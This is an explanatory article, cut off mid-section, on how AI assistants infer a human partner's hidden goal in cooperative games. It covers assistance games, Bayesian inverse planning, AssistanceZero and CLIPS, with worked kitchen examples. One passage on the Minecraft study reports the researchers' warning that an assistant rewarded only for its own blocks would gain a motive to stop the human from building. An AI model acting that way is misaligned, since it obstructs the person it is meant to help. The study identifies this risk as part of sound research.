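# Inferring a human partner's intention in cooperative games and checking whether it has been satisfied

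## The problem: two players, one of whom knows the goal

In a cooperative game, the players share one score. Artificial intelligence researchers use such games to study how one player, an AI system (the *assistant*), can help the other, a person (the *human partner*), achieve a goal that the assistant doesn't know at the start. The human partner may say something about the goal but usually doesn't describe it fully, so the assistant has to work out the rest from the partner's words and actions.

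*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and serve orders against the clock. The human partner says, "Chop 3 tomatoes." The assistant chops three and reports, "I've chopped 3." The human then says, "one more."

Out of context, "one more" could refer to an onion or a bowl of soup. Anyone who heard the earlier command to chop three tomatoes knows that it means chopping one more tomato. The words "one more" are the *request*. The *intention* is what the human partner currently wants brought about, whether or not they have said it. A program cannot compute with an intention directly, so it needs a formal stand-in called the *goal*, which is usually a set of game states that would count as success. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance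 via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a set of states in which the game may end.

An assistant can understand a request and still easily misrepresent the intention behind it. Suppose there are three chopped tomatoes on the counter, the human partner asks for one more, and the assistant represents the intention as "all states with four chopped tomatoes on the counter". If the partner has meanwhile dropped one of the first three into a pot, the assistant will chop two more instead of one. Some requests contain no instruction. Liu and colleagues collected commands that players commonly give, including the remark that a soup order is about to time out, which is a way of asking somebody to cook the soup.

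The exchange also doesn't show whether the human partner wanted four tomatoes all along or changed their mind after seeing three, and people do both. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue from the psychology of office work that people's goals are partly unspoken, sometimes unknown even to themselves, and change as they go. Goals also have layers. The tomatoes are for a soup, the soup is for an order, and the order is for points. A request can specify the tomatoes precisely without mentioning the soup.

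The assistant must therefore infer the intention, decide what to do while still unsure, and judge whether the intention has been satisfied, which is the *completion check*. While unsure, it can ask a question, wait and watch, or act on its best guess. If the assistant had reported success after two tomatoes, that would have been a *false success*. If it had kept chopping after the third because it never noticed that the command was complete, that would have been a *missed stop*. Even a correct count doesn't guarantee that the intention has been satisfied. The report "I've chopped 3" matched the request, but the human partner still wanted another tomato.

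### The assistance game

The standard formal model of this situation is the *assistance game*. An assistant and a human partner act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on something only the human can see. Because they share the reward, the assistant has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to make this easy.

In symbols, following Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the game has these parts:

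- $S$, the set of states the world can be in. In a kitchen, a state $s$ records where the cooks stand and what is on the counters and in the pots.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human partner and to the assistant (R is for "robot").
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the players take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ in state $s$.
- $\Theta$, the possible values of the hidden quantity $\theta$ on which the reward depends. When each $\theta$ picks out one goal, $\Theta$ is the *goal space*, the list or range of goals the assistant is able to consider.
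- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0(s, \theta)$, the probabilities of the different starting states and hidden values.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of $s$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human partner sees both, the assistant only $s$. At each step $t$ both players act, each sees what the other did, both collect the reward, and the world moves to its next state. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. The human partner's policy $\pi_H$ can use $\theta$; the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can use only the history of states and actions so far. What the two should maximise together is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

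$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the game. The reward can be simple. For example, *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) gives its household assistant a reward of 1 when the state satisfies the goal and subtracts a penalty for each action the assistant takes.

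The assistant's *belief* $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability it assigns to each possible goal given what it has seen up to step $t$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so an assistant that keeps its belief up to date can forget the rest of the history without doing worse. Because $\theta$ is the only private information in the game, the proof can treat the two players' joint problem as a single decision-maker's problem with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, the number of world states times the number of possible goals.

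To update its beliefs from an observed action, by Bayes' rule or an approximation to it, the assistant needs a *human model*, which is an assumption about how a person with a given goal would act and speak. Fetching a lettuce is evidence that someone wants lettuce soup only to the extent that they would have been less likely to fetch it if they wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the update depends on both the observed action and the human partner's whole policy, including what they would have done under other goals. Once the designer fixes a human model, the human partner becomes, mathematically, part of the assistant's environment. This leaves a one-player problem of acting under uncertainty, which is the form most working systems use.

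The formalism assumes that the true $\theta$ lies in $\Theta$ and that both players know the prior probability of each value. Either assumption may not hold when a real person works with an assistant whose goal space someone else defined.

### Where the model came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the hidden-goal version, a user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook, then takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees every action the user takes but never the goal. It can usually choose a "noop", which means doing nothing, so waiting has a value like any other action. The model treats the user's policy as given, however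 clumsy it is, and the assistant adapts to it.

They also showed that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have perfectly predictable effects. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class, so practical assistants use approximations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came to this problem because they worried about machines that pursue the wrong objective. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring what a person is trying to achieve by watching them. They objected that the older technique assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching. In their game the human is also a player, and may choose a slightly wasteful action because it helps the machine infer the goal.

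In one of their examples, the human partner and the assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human partner goes first and makes two items. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the assistant sees two staples and assumes the human partner chose as if working alone, it learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. If all values of $\theta$ were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human partner makes one of each instead, the assistant concludes that $\theta$ is about one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the first move but gains 4.1 on the second.

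The two frameworks are otherwise similar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of theirs. Chat messages fit in easily because they can be treated as actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this for assistants built on *language models*, AI systems trained on text that can interpret and write messages. In its model, the state includes the conversation so far, and the reward is lower when the user has to read a question, write an answer or put up with a wrong action. The user may also correct the assistant after it acts, so the assistant can find out what the user wants without asking first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the framework to two players who meet repeatedly and must each learn how to play.

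### Why study this in games

Games are useful for studying this problem mainly because the experimenter can know the human partner's goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindZero* that reliable records of what people had in mind are extremely difficult and costly to collect for help around the house or on the web. In a game, the experimenter can draw a goal at random, show it to the human partner, hide it from the assistant, and later check the assistant's guess against it.

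A wrong model of the human can also hurt an AI player in a cooperative game in a way that it does not in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, an AI player that plans for a perfect opponent expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, an AI player that plans for a perfect partner expects 8, but gets 1 if the human picks the wrong branch.

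The assistant also has too little time to keep gathering evidence until it is certain. In the version of Overcooked that Liu and colleagues built, most orders expire after 60 seconds and carry a 5-point penalty if nobody fills them, and a finished soup left in its pot for 25 seconds catches fire. A question that takes ten seconds to ask and answer uses a sixth of the time available to fill one of these orders.

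Finally, the assistant's help can be measured by how many actions it saves the player. Fern and colleagues built a maze of 49 squares in which a player fetches wood, food or gold and must open a door to enter each new square, unless the assistant has already opened the right one. Compared with the fewest actions the task takes without help, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. With twelve graduate students as players, the two assistants they tested saved 51 and 55 percent. Comparing these results with the 25 and 78 percent figures shows how much of the possible benefit the assistants obtained without being told the goal.

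A few environments recur in this research:

- **Overcooked.** In the research version by Carroll and colleagues, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points, so both know the goal from the start and the difficulty lies in coordination. Uncertainty about what the partner wants enters with later versions that add recipes, such as the one in *NestRL* (2026), or chat, as Liu and colleagues did.
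- **Doors, Keys and Gems.** This is a grid puzzle, used by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, in which a player collects keys to reach one of several coloured gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a key spent on the wrong door is gone. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, added a robot helper that can fetch keys and open doors but may not pick up gems.
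- **Household simulators.** In the Online Watch-And-Help challenge by Puig and colleagues, somebody sets a table or stocks a fridge in a virtual apartment, and the goal is a list of how many of which objects belong where. The helper does not see the list, or even which type of chore it belongs to.
- **Minecraft building.** Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, have a human partner build a house from blocks according to a plan that the assistant cannot see, with a point gained for each correct change to a block and a point lost for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, against fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games.

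Not every cooking game tests whether a player can infer a partner's intention. In *DuoCook* (2026), a cooking benchmark, one AI model controls both cooks, so the benchmark tests planning without an independent partner whose intention needs inferring. Even the best of these games give the human partner an explicit goal that usually stays fixed for the whole round. This makes scoring possible but leaves out the half-formed and shifting aims that Molinaro and colleagues describe.

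### A kitchen to reason with

In a small example for comparing the methods, a human partner and an assistant share a kitchen with lettuce, onions and tomatoes. The human partner wants one soup but has not yet said which. The menu, taken from Liu and colleagues, has four soups, but the assistant's designer included only three in its goal space.

| Soup | Ingredients | Assistant's starting belief |
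|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | lettuce, onion | 1/3 |
| Bob Soup | lettuce, tomato | 1/3 |
| Cathy Soup | onion, tomato | 1/3 |
| David Soup | lettuce, onion, tomato | not considered |

The equal thirds, like every other number used with this kitchen, are invented for illustration. In the notation above, $\Theta$ has three members, and the goal for Alice Soup is the set of all states in which a cook has served an Alice Soup.

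Each ingredient appears in two of the three soups that the assistant considers. A cook who picks up a lettuce is probably not making Cathy Soup, but could be making either Alice Soup or Bob Soup. A cook who wants David Soup, which the assistant does not consider, will also start with a lettuce, an onion or a tomato, and the assistant will interpret that first move as a step towards one of the three soups it does consider.

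## Inferring the goal from what the partner does

People constantly guess each other's goals from their actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of guessing into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. *Inverse planning* starts with the actions and looks for the goal that would make them sensible. An assistant can do this in three steps:

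1. List the possible goals and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, work out how likely a person with that goal would be to do what the partner just did.
3. Multiply each goal's probability by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The third step is Bayes' rule. If the human partner takes action $a^H_t$ in state $s_t$, the assistant's belief in each goal $\theta$ changes from $b_t(\theta)$ to

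$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')\, b_t(\theta')}$$

The likelihood $P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ comes from the human model. Baker and colleagues assumed that people are roughly rational: they usually take the best action for their goal, sometimes a slightly worse one and rarely a much worse one. The standard way to write this is the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax:

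$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}$$

Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ for someone with goal $\theta$, including the value of what follows. The sum runs over every action the person could have taken, so the probability of an action depends on the alternatives.

When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, the person picks actions at random, so watching them reveals nothing about their goal. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably they pick the best action. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, they always pick a best action, choosing evenly among ties.

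### One chopped lettuce

In the example kitchen, the assistant starts with a belief of 1/3 in each of Alice, Bob and Cathy Soup. Suppose chopping an ingredient the soup needs is worth 1.5 more than chopping one it doesn't need, and $\beta$ is 1. A cook making Alice Soup, which needs lettuce and onion, then starts with lettuce with probability 0.45, onion with probability 0.45 and tomato with probability 0.10. The other two soups work the same way.

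The human partner chops a lettuce.

| Soup | Belief before | Likelihood of chopping lettuce | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.45 |
| Bob Soup | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.45 |
| Cathy Soup | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

(The new beliefs equal the likelihoods only because the starting beliefs were equal and these three likelihoods happen to add up to 1.)

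Cathy Soup is now unlikely, but the assistant has learned nothing about whether the partner wants Alice Soup or Bob Soup. David Soup, which the designer left out, stays at zero probability however much the partner chops, because zero times anything is zero. Real kitchens have the same ambiguity between goals. Baker and colleagues mention a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which is a sensible first step towards either a frittata or a soufflé.

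Assuming a more rational partner helps rule out Cathy Soup, but it doesn't help the assistant choose between Alice and Bob, because lettuce is an equally good first step for both. With $\beta$ at 2, the beliefs become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. With $\beta$ at infinity, they become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a general version of this result, which it calls an inference ceiling. When an action is optimal under two goals, no assumed level of rationality can make the assistant certain of either one. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, placed in either order. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

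Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the low shape, and the human, who wants the low shape, puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder of the low shape would always do this, and a perfectly rational builder of the tall shape would do it half the time. The robot's belief in the low shape therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

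The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the human had put the third block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side. Either way they end up with the tall shape, and the human could not prevent it. This happens whenever the robot's starting belief in the low shape is below 1/3.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* addresses this problem by changing the robot's model of the human. The robot assumes that the human chooses with the robot's reaction in mind, as in the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Someone who wants the tall shape then has a reason to place the third block on top, since that rules out the low shape completely. Placing the block at the side therefore signals the low shape, and for a perfectly rational human the robot's belief in the low shape goes to 1. Real people may not choose their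 moves as signals, but the paper argues that a robot built this way at least responds more to what the human does, whether or not the model of the human is accurate. It supports this with calculations for the block example and reports no tests with people.

This kind of reasoning wouldn't help in the kitchen, because the three soups are symmetrical. A cook who wants Alice Soup has no more reason to signal with lettuce than with onion. The players would need to agree on a code beforehand, or the cook could name the soup.

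### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses follow these formulas. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and a wall in the way. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

While the dot was on a shortest path to both A and B, the volunteers rated the two about equally likely. They became confident only when the dot had passed the wall and turned towards A or B. They also considered what the dot could have done instead. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall anyway, the volunteers thought B less likely than when the dot made the same movements around a wall with no gap. The Boltzmann formula gives this result too, because a detour is a poor action only when a shortcut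 is available.

The researchers then compared the ratings with several versions of inverse planning. The version that assumed the dot had one fixed destination had a correlation of 0.82 with the volunteers' ratings, and the version that allowed the destination to change had a correlation of 0.97. But a simple rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. Most of the mazes were too easy to distinguish this rule from the changing-destination version. The rule failed mainly where the latest step fitted both A and B but the earlier path favoured one of them.

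Two further experiments separated the models more clearly. In the first, volunteers looked back over a finished path and judged where the dot had been heading earlier. The changing-destination model had a correlation of 0.95 with their judgments, compared with 0.57 for the fixed-destination model. In the second, volunteers saw several routes and predicted the next one. The best model allowed for a stop on the way and had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the changing-destination model. As well as listing the right destinations, the assistant therefore has to allow for partners who change their minds or have something else to do first.

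An assistant that leaves out these possibilities will mistake them for clumsiness. The fixed-destination model fitted the first experiment best with $\beta$ at 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as a mistake. The changing-destination model fitted best with $\beta$ at 2. A low $\beta$ may therefore mean that the partner is erratic, or that the assistant's model of the partner is missing something. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the second reading. It treats $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its human model and infers it together with the person's destination. If the person stops behaving as the model predicts, $\beta$ falls, and the robot's predictions spread over more possible movements.

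These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret others' movements, but weaker evidence about how people act, since the experimenters drew the dot's paths. An assistant needs a model of how people act, and in a more complicated game the Boltzmann formula does much worse.

### When there are too many goals to list

Inverse planning requires a likelihood for every possible goal, which is easy when the goal is one of three soups. The Minecraft building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, far too many to check one by one. Giving every arrangement of blocks the same prior probability would also be a poor starting point, because hardly any arrangement looks like a house.

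The game takes place in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each space holds one of ten types of block, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions in total, most of which are impossible at any given moment. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing. Some ways of helping, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

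The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The assistant plays many rounds with a simulated human, and PPO adjusts it so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The simulated human took 200 actions to place and break blocks when building alone, and 203 with the PPO assistant, which built 0 percent of the house.

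Laidlaw and colleagues think this happened because the reward was too noisy. The two players share it, so it varies with the human's actions as well as the assistant's. Even a sensible guess about where a block belongs is sometimes wrong and loses a point. At the start of training, the assistant places blocks almost at random, and nearly all of them are wrong. At that stage, PPO most easily learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. Once the assistant stops doing both, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to do them well.

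To fix this, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with a training bonus for choosing the right type of block. The best PPO assistant then built about 7 percent of the house, and the human's actions fell to 191. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. The assistant now has a reason to stop the human from placing blocks, so that it can place them itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing by doing this, because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

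### How AssistanceZero works

PPO had to learn what the human wanted and how to act on it at the same time, from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed instead, separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. An assistant has no such information about what the human will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both.

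The network takes in the history of the game so far and has four outputs:

- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward the two players can expect from here on.
- **Goal:** for every space in the grid, the probability that the finished house has each type of block there.
- **Human action:** the probability of each thing the human might do next.

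To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search, which tries out possible futures one at a time. In each try, it picks an action for itself, favouring those that the policy output rates highly, those that did well in earlier tries and those it has seldom tried. It then draws a human action at random from the network's predictions, works out the resulting state, and repeats these steps until it reaches a state it has not yet examined. It uses the value output to estimate how well the game will go from there, and uses the result to update its estimates for all the steps that led to that state. After 100 such tries in training, it prefers the action it has tried most often.

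Because the assistant can't see the plan, it has to estimate the reward at each step by averaging over the plans it considers possible:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after the two new actions, and $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$ is the network's prediction of the goal. The assistant can compute this sum without considering each of the $10^{400}$ houses, because whether a block scores depends only on the space where the player puts it. If the network gives a space a 0.7 chance of being stone and a 0.3 chance of being empty, placing a stone there has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

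This shortcut loses some information. In the kitchen, it would replace beliefs about soups with beliefs about ingredients. After the partner chops the lettuce, the probabilities would be 0.90 for lettuce, 0.55 for onion and 0.55 for tomato. They omit the fact that every soup on the assistant's list has exactly two ingredients, so a lettuce soup with onion can't also have tomato. AssistanceZero recovers some of this information because the network makes new predictions after every action, including the imagined ones. Once an onion goes into the pot, the network can lower its estimate for tomato.

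The policy output learns to match the choices of the tree search, and the value output learns from the rewards that followed. The goal and human-action outputs learn from the actual houses and the simulated human's actions, which are much clearer signals than the reward. An extra training term keeps the goal predictions from drifting towards the latest few houses. In a separate test, removing this term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 percent. Removing the part of the network that remembers earlier steps cut it to about zero, as one would expect, since the evidence about the house is spread over everything the human has done.

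With the same simulated human that PPO had failed to help, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the tree search after training and used only the policy output, so the search is apparently needed only during training.

### Eight models of a human builder

The simulated human in these tests was a neural network that imitated recordings of people. An assistant trained with a bad imitation might be useless to real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior.

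The researchers trained two of the models, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, only to score as many points as possible by building a house whose plan the models could see. The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann formula. Three others used behaviour cloning, which means learning from recordings to predict what a person will do next. There were 18 recordings of five people. In half of the recordings the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. One model learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings and one from all 18. The last three models used piKL, which runs a tree search for high-scoring actions but starts from the predictions of a behaviour-cloning model, so that the result stays close to what people do.

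The researchers measured prediction error by cross-entropy (lower is better), which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. They also had each model build alone and compared its speed with people's.

| Human model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with an assistant | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
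| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Behaviour cloning, with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-driven models predict people far less accurately than any of the others. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15 percent, and an error of 12.23 means a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

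One reason is that these models are too good at the game. After five minutes, the PPO model had finished 96 percent of the house, while people had finished 42 percent. Another reason is probably that a builder can lay the same blocks in a huge number of orders for about the same reward. People have habits, such as finishing one wall before starting the next, and a model that knows only the reward can't learn them. This problem hardly arises in a maze with three destinations, because there are few good routes.

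The behaviour-cloning models have the opposite weakness. They predict single actions well but build too slowly, because small errors accumulate until the model is in a situation that none of the recordings cover. The piKL models are slightly less accurate but build at nearly the speed of people. To get this balance, the researchers had to tune how closely the search follows the imitation. When the search followed it less closely, the model built faster than people and predicted their actions less well.

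They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with the other seven. Assistants trained with the reward-driven models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. For the remaining tests they used the piKL model based on all 18 recordings. Its search assumes that the other player stands still, so this simulated human doesn't plan its moves as signals to the assistant.

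### Results with simulated and real people

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants using methods closer to those behind today's language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the plan removed, and acted when it was confident of what the human would do. Code autocomplete works in roughly the same way. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had acted as assistant in the recordings.

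| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about a quarter of its actions, and the pair finished slightly more of the house, 92.6 percent compared with 90.0. The comparison with the imitation assistant is not quite even, because AssistanceZero had trained with the same human model that the researchers used for this test. The imitation assistant also had only nine recordings of the expert to learn from, and might have done better with many more.

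The study with real people removes the first of these advantages. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place and break. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. With so few participants, the averages are uncertain by up to half a point, but the differences between them are larger than that.

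Participants were most impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this. In terms of inverse planning, a person who wanted a taller wall would almost never break a block at the top of it, so breaking one is strong evidence that the wall should be lower. Because most houses have level walls, it is also evidence that the neighbouring blocks should be removed.

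There is no proof that AssistanceZero comes close to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a repeated version of the game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives efficient methods with which the players eventually earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. But this limit concerns the worst case, and the houses people build are much more predictable.

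### Proposing goals instead of listing them

AssistanceZero doesn't need a list of goals because every house is a grid of blocks, and the network can predict each block separately. Many goals can't be divided into parts this easily. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short list of possible goals and changes it during the task. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example to make a snack, while the robot tries to work out what the person is doing and help with the movement.

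A language model reads a description of the scene and a history of what the person has done so far, and proposes goals such as "open the oven". The system asks it many times in parallel and groups together answers that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it estimates the chance that the next proposal would be one it has already seen:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have been proposed exactly once. With 40 proposals and two such goals, $\hat{C}$ is 0.95, the value at which the system stops. Goals that were proposed more often get a higher starting probability.

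From then on, the method is ordinary inverse planning. The likelihood of the person's joystick movement under each goal follows a Boltzmann formula, where $Q$ measures how closely the movement matches what the robot would do for that goal. The language model proposes new goals as the scene changes. For instance, opening the oven makes "put food in the oven" a likely next step. NOPA, the household assistant of Puig and colleagues, also uses a changing set of guesses about the person's goal.

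A short list can easily leave out the goal the person wants, so Fu and colleagues took several precautions. They cap each goal's probability at 0.95. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and the language model uses this information when it next proposes goals. Even when the robot helps, its movement counts for only a tenth of the total, so the person can always override it. Zhang and colleagues, whose MindZero assistant also has to generate its own guesses, point out that an assistant that commits too early may help towards the wrong goal and then have to change course.

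Twelve people tried the robot arm with the new assistance system. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered the arm unaided, but they spent less of that time using the joystick. Eleven of them preferred the new system to the alternatives, which included two earlier assistance systems. One of the earlier systems had often interrupted them with wrong guesses about their goal. The new system starts to help only when it assigns one goal a probability above 0.8. It would not yet help a cook who had chopped a single lettuce, because Alice Soup and Bob Soup would each have a probability of 0.45.

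## Combining what the partner says with what they do

After one chopped lettuce, the assistant in the example kitchen can't tell whether the human partner is making Alice Soup or Bob Soup. The partner then says, "I need a tomato." Suppose that someone making Bob Soup or Cathy Soup, which both contain tomato, would say this with probability 0.40, and that someone making Alice Soup would say it with probability 0.02, perhaps by mistake.

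The assistant can update its beliefs from this sentence exactly as it did from the chopping.

| Soup | Belief after the lettuce | Likelihood of the words | Product | Belief after both | Belief from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bob Soup | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Cathy Soup | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The partner's words alone would have left Bob Soup and Cathy Soup tied. Of the soups the assistant considers, only Bob Soup fits both the partner's words and their actions well.

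This calculation assumes that, for a given soup, what the cook says doesn't depend on what they have just done. But a cook who has already chopped the lettuce will probably ask for whatever is still missing. To capture this, the assistant needs a model of the cook in which words and actions come from the same plan.

### Words help early, actions help later

Ying and colleagues built such a model for an outside observer of the game Doors, Keys and Gems. The observer watches a human and a robot play as a team and guesses which of four gems they are after. In each of 20 episodes, the human gives the robot one instruction at the start, such as to unlock the blue door. The researchers showed the episodes to 120 people, half of whom never saw the instructions, and paused each episode several times to ask for a guess. The table gives the average probability that the people and the model assigned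 to the correct gem.

| | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Without an instruction, the observer can at first only guess which of four gems the partner wants. The instruction more than doubles the probability the observer assigns to the correct gem before anyone has moved, but by the end the partner's actions alone reveal almost as much as the actions and instruction together. An assistant needs the early information most, because there is little left to help with once the partner is standing next to the gem.

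The observer can also learn from the fact that the human spoke at all. In the model, the human speaks with probability 0.95 if their plan needs something from the robot and 0.05 if it doesn't. In one maze, the human could walk straight to the green gem, while the other three lay behind locked doors. Asking the robot to unlock the blue door was therefore evidence against green, and also against red, which was closer to a different door. That left yellow and blue as the likelier goals, and people who saw the instruction also favoured those two.

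Across all the episodes, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the guesses of people who saw the instructions. When the researchers withheld the instructions from the model but not from the people, the correlation fell to 0.87.

### How CLIPS interprets an instruction

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned this observer into an assistant, which they call CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS assumes that the human has already planned for both players. This avoids an endless regress in which the assistant thinks about what the human thinks the assistant thinks. In the human model:

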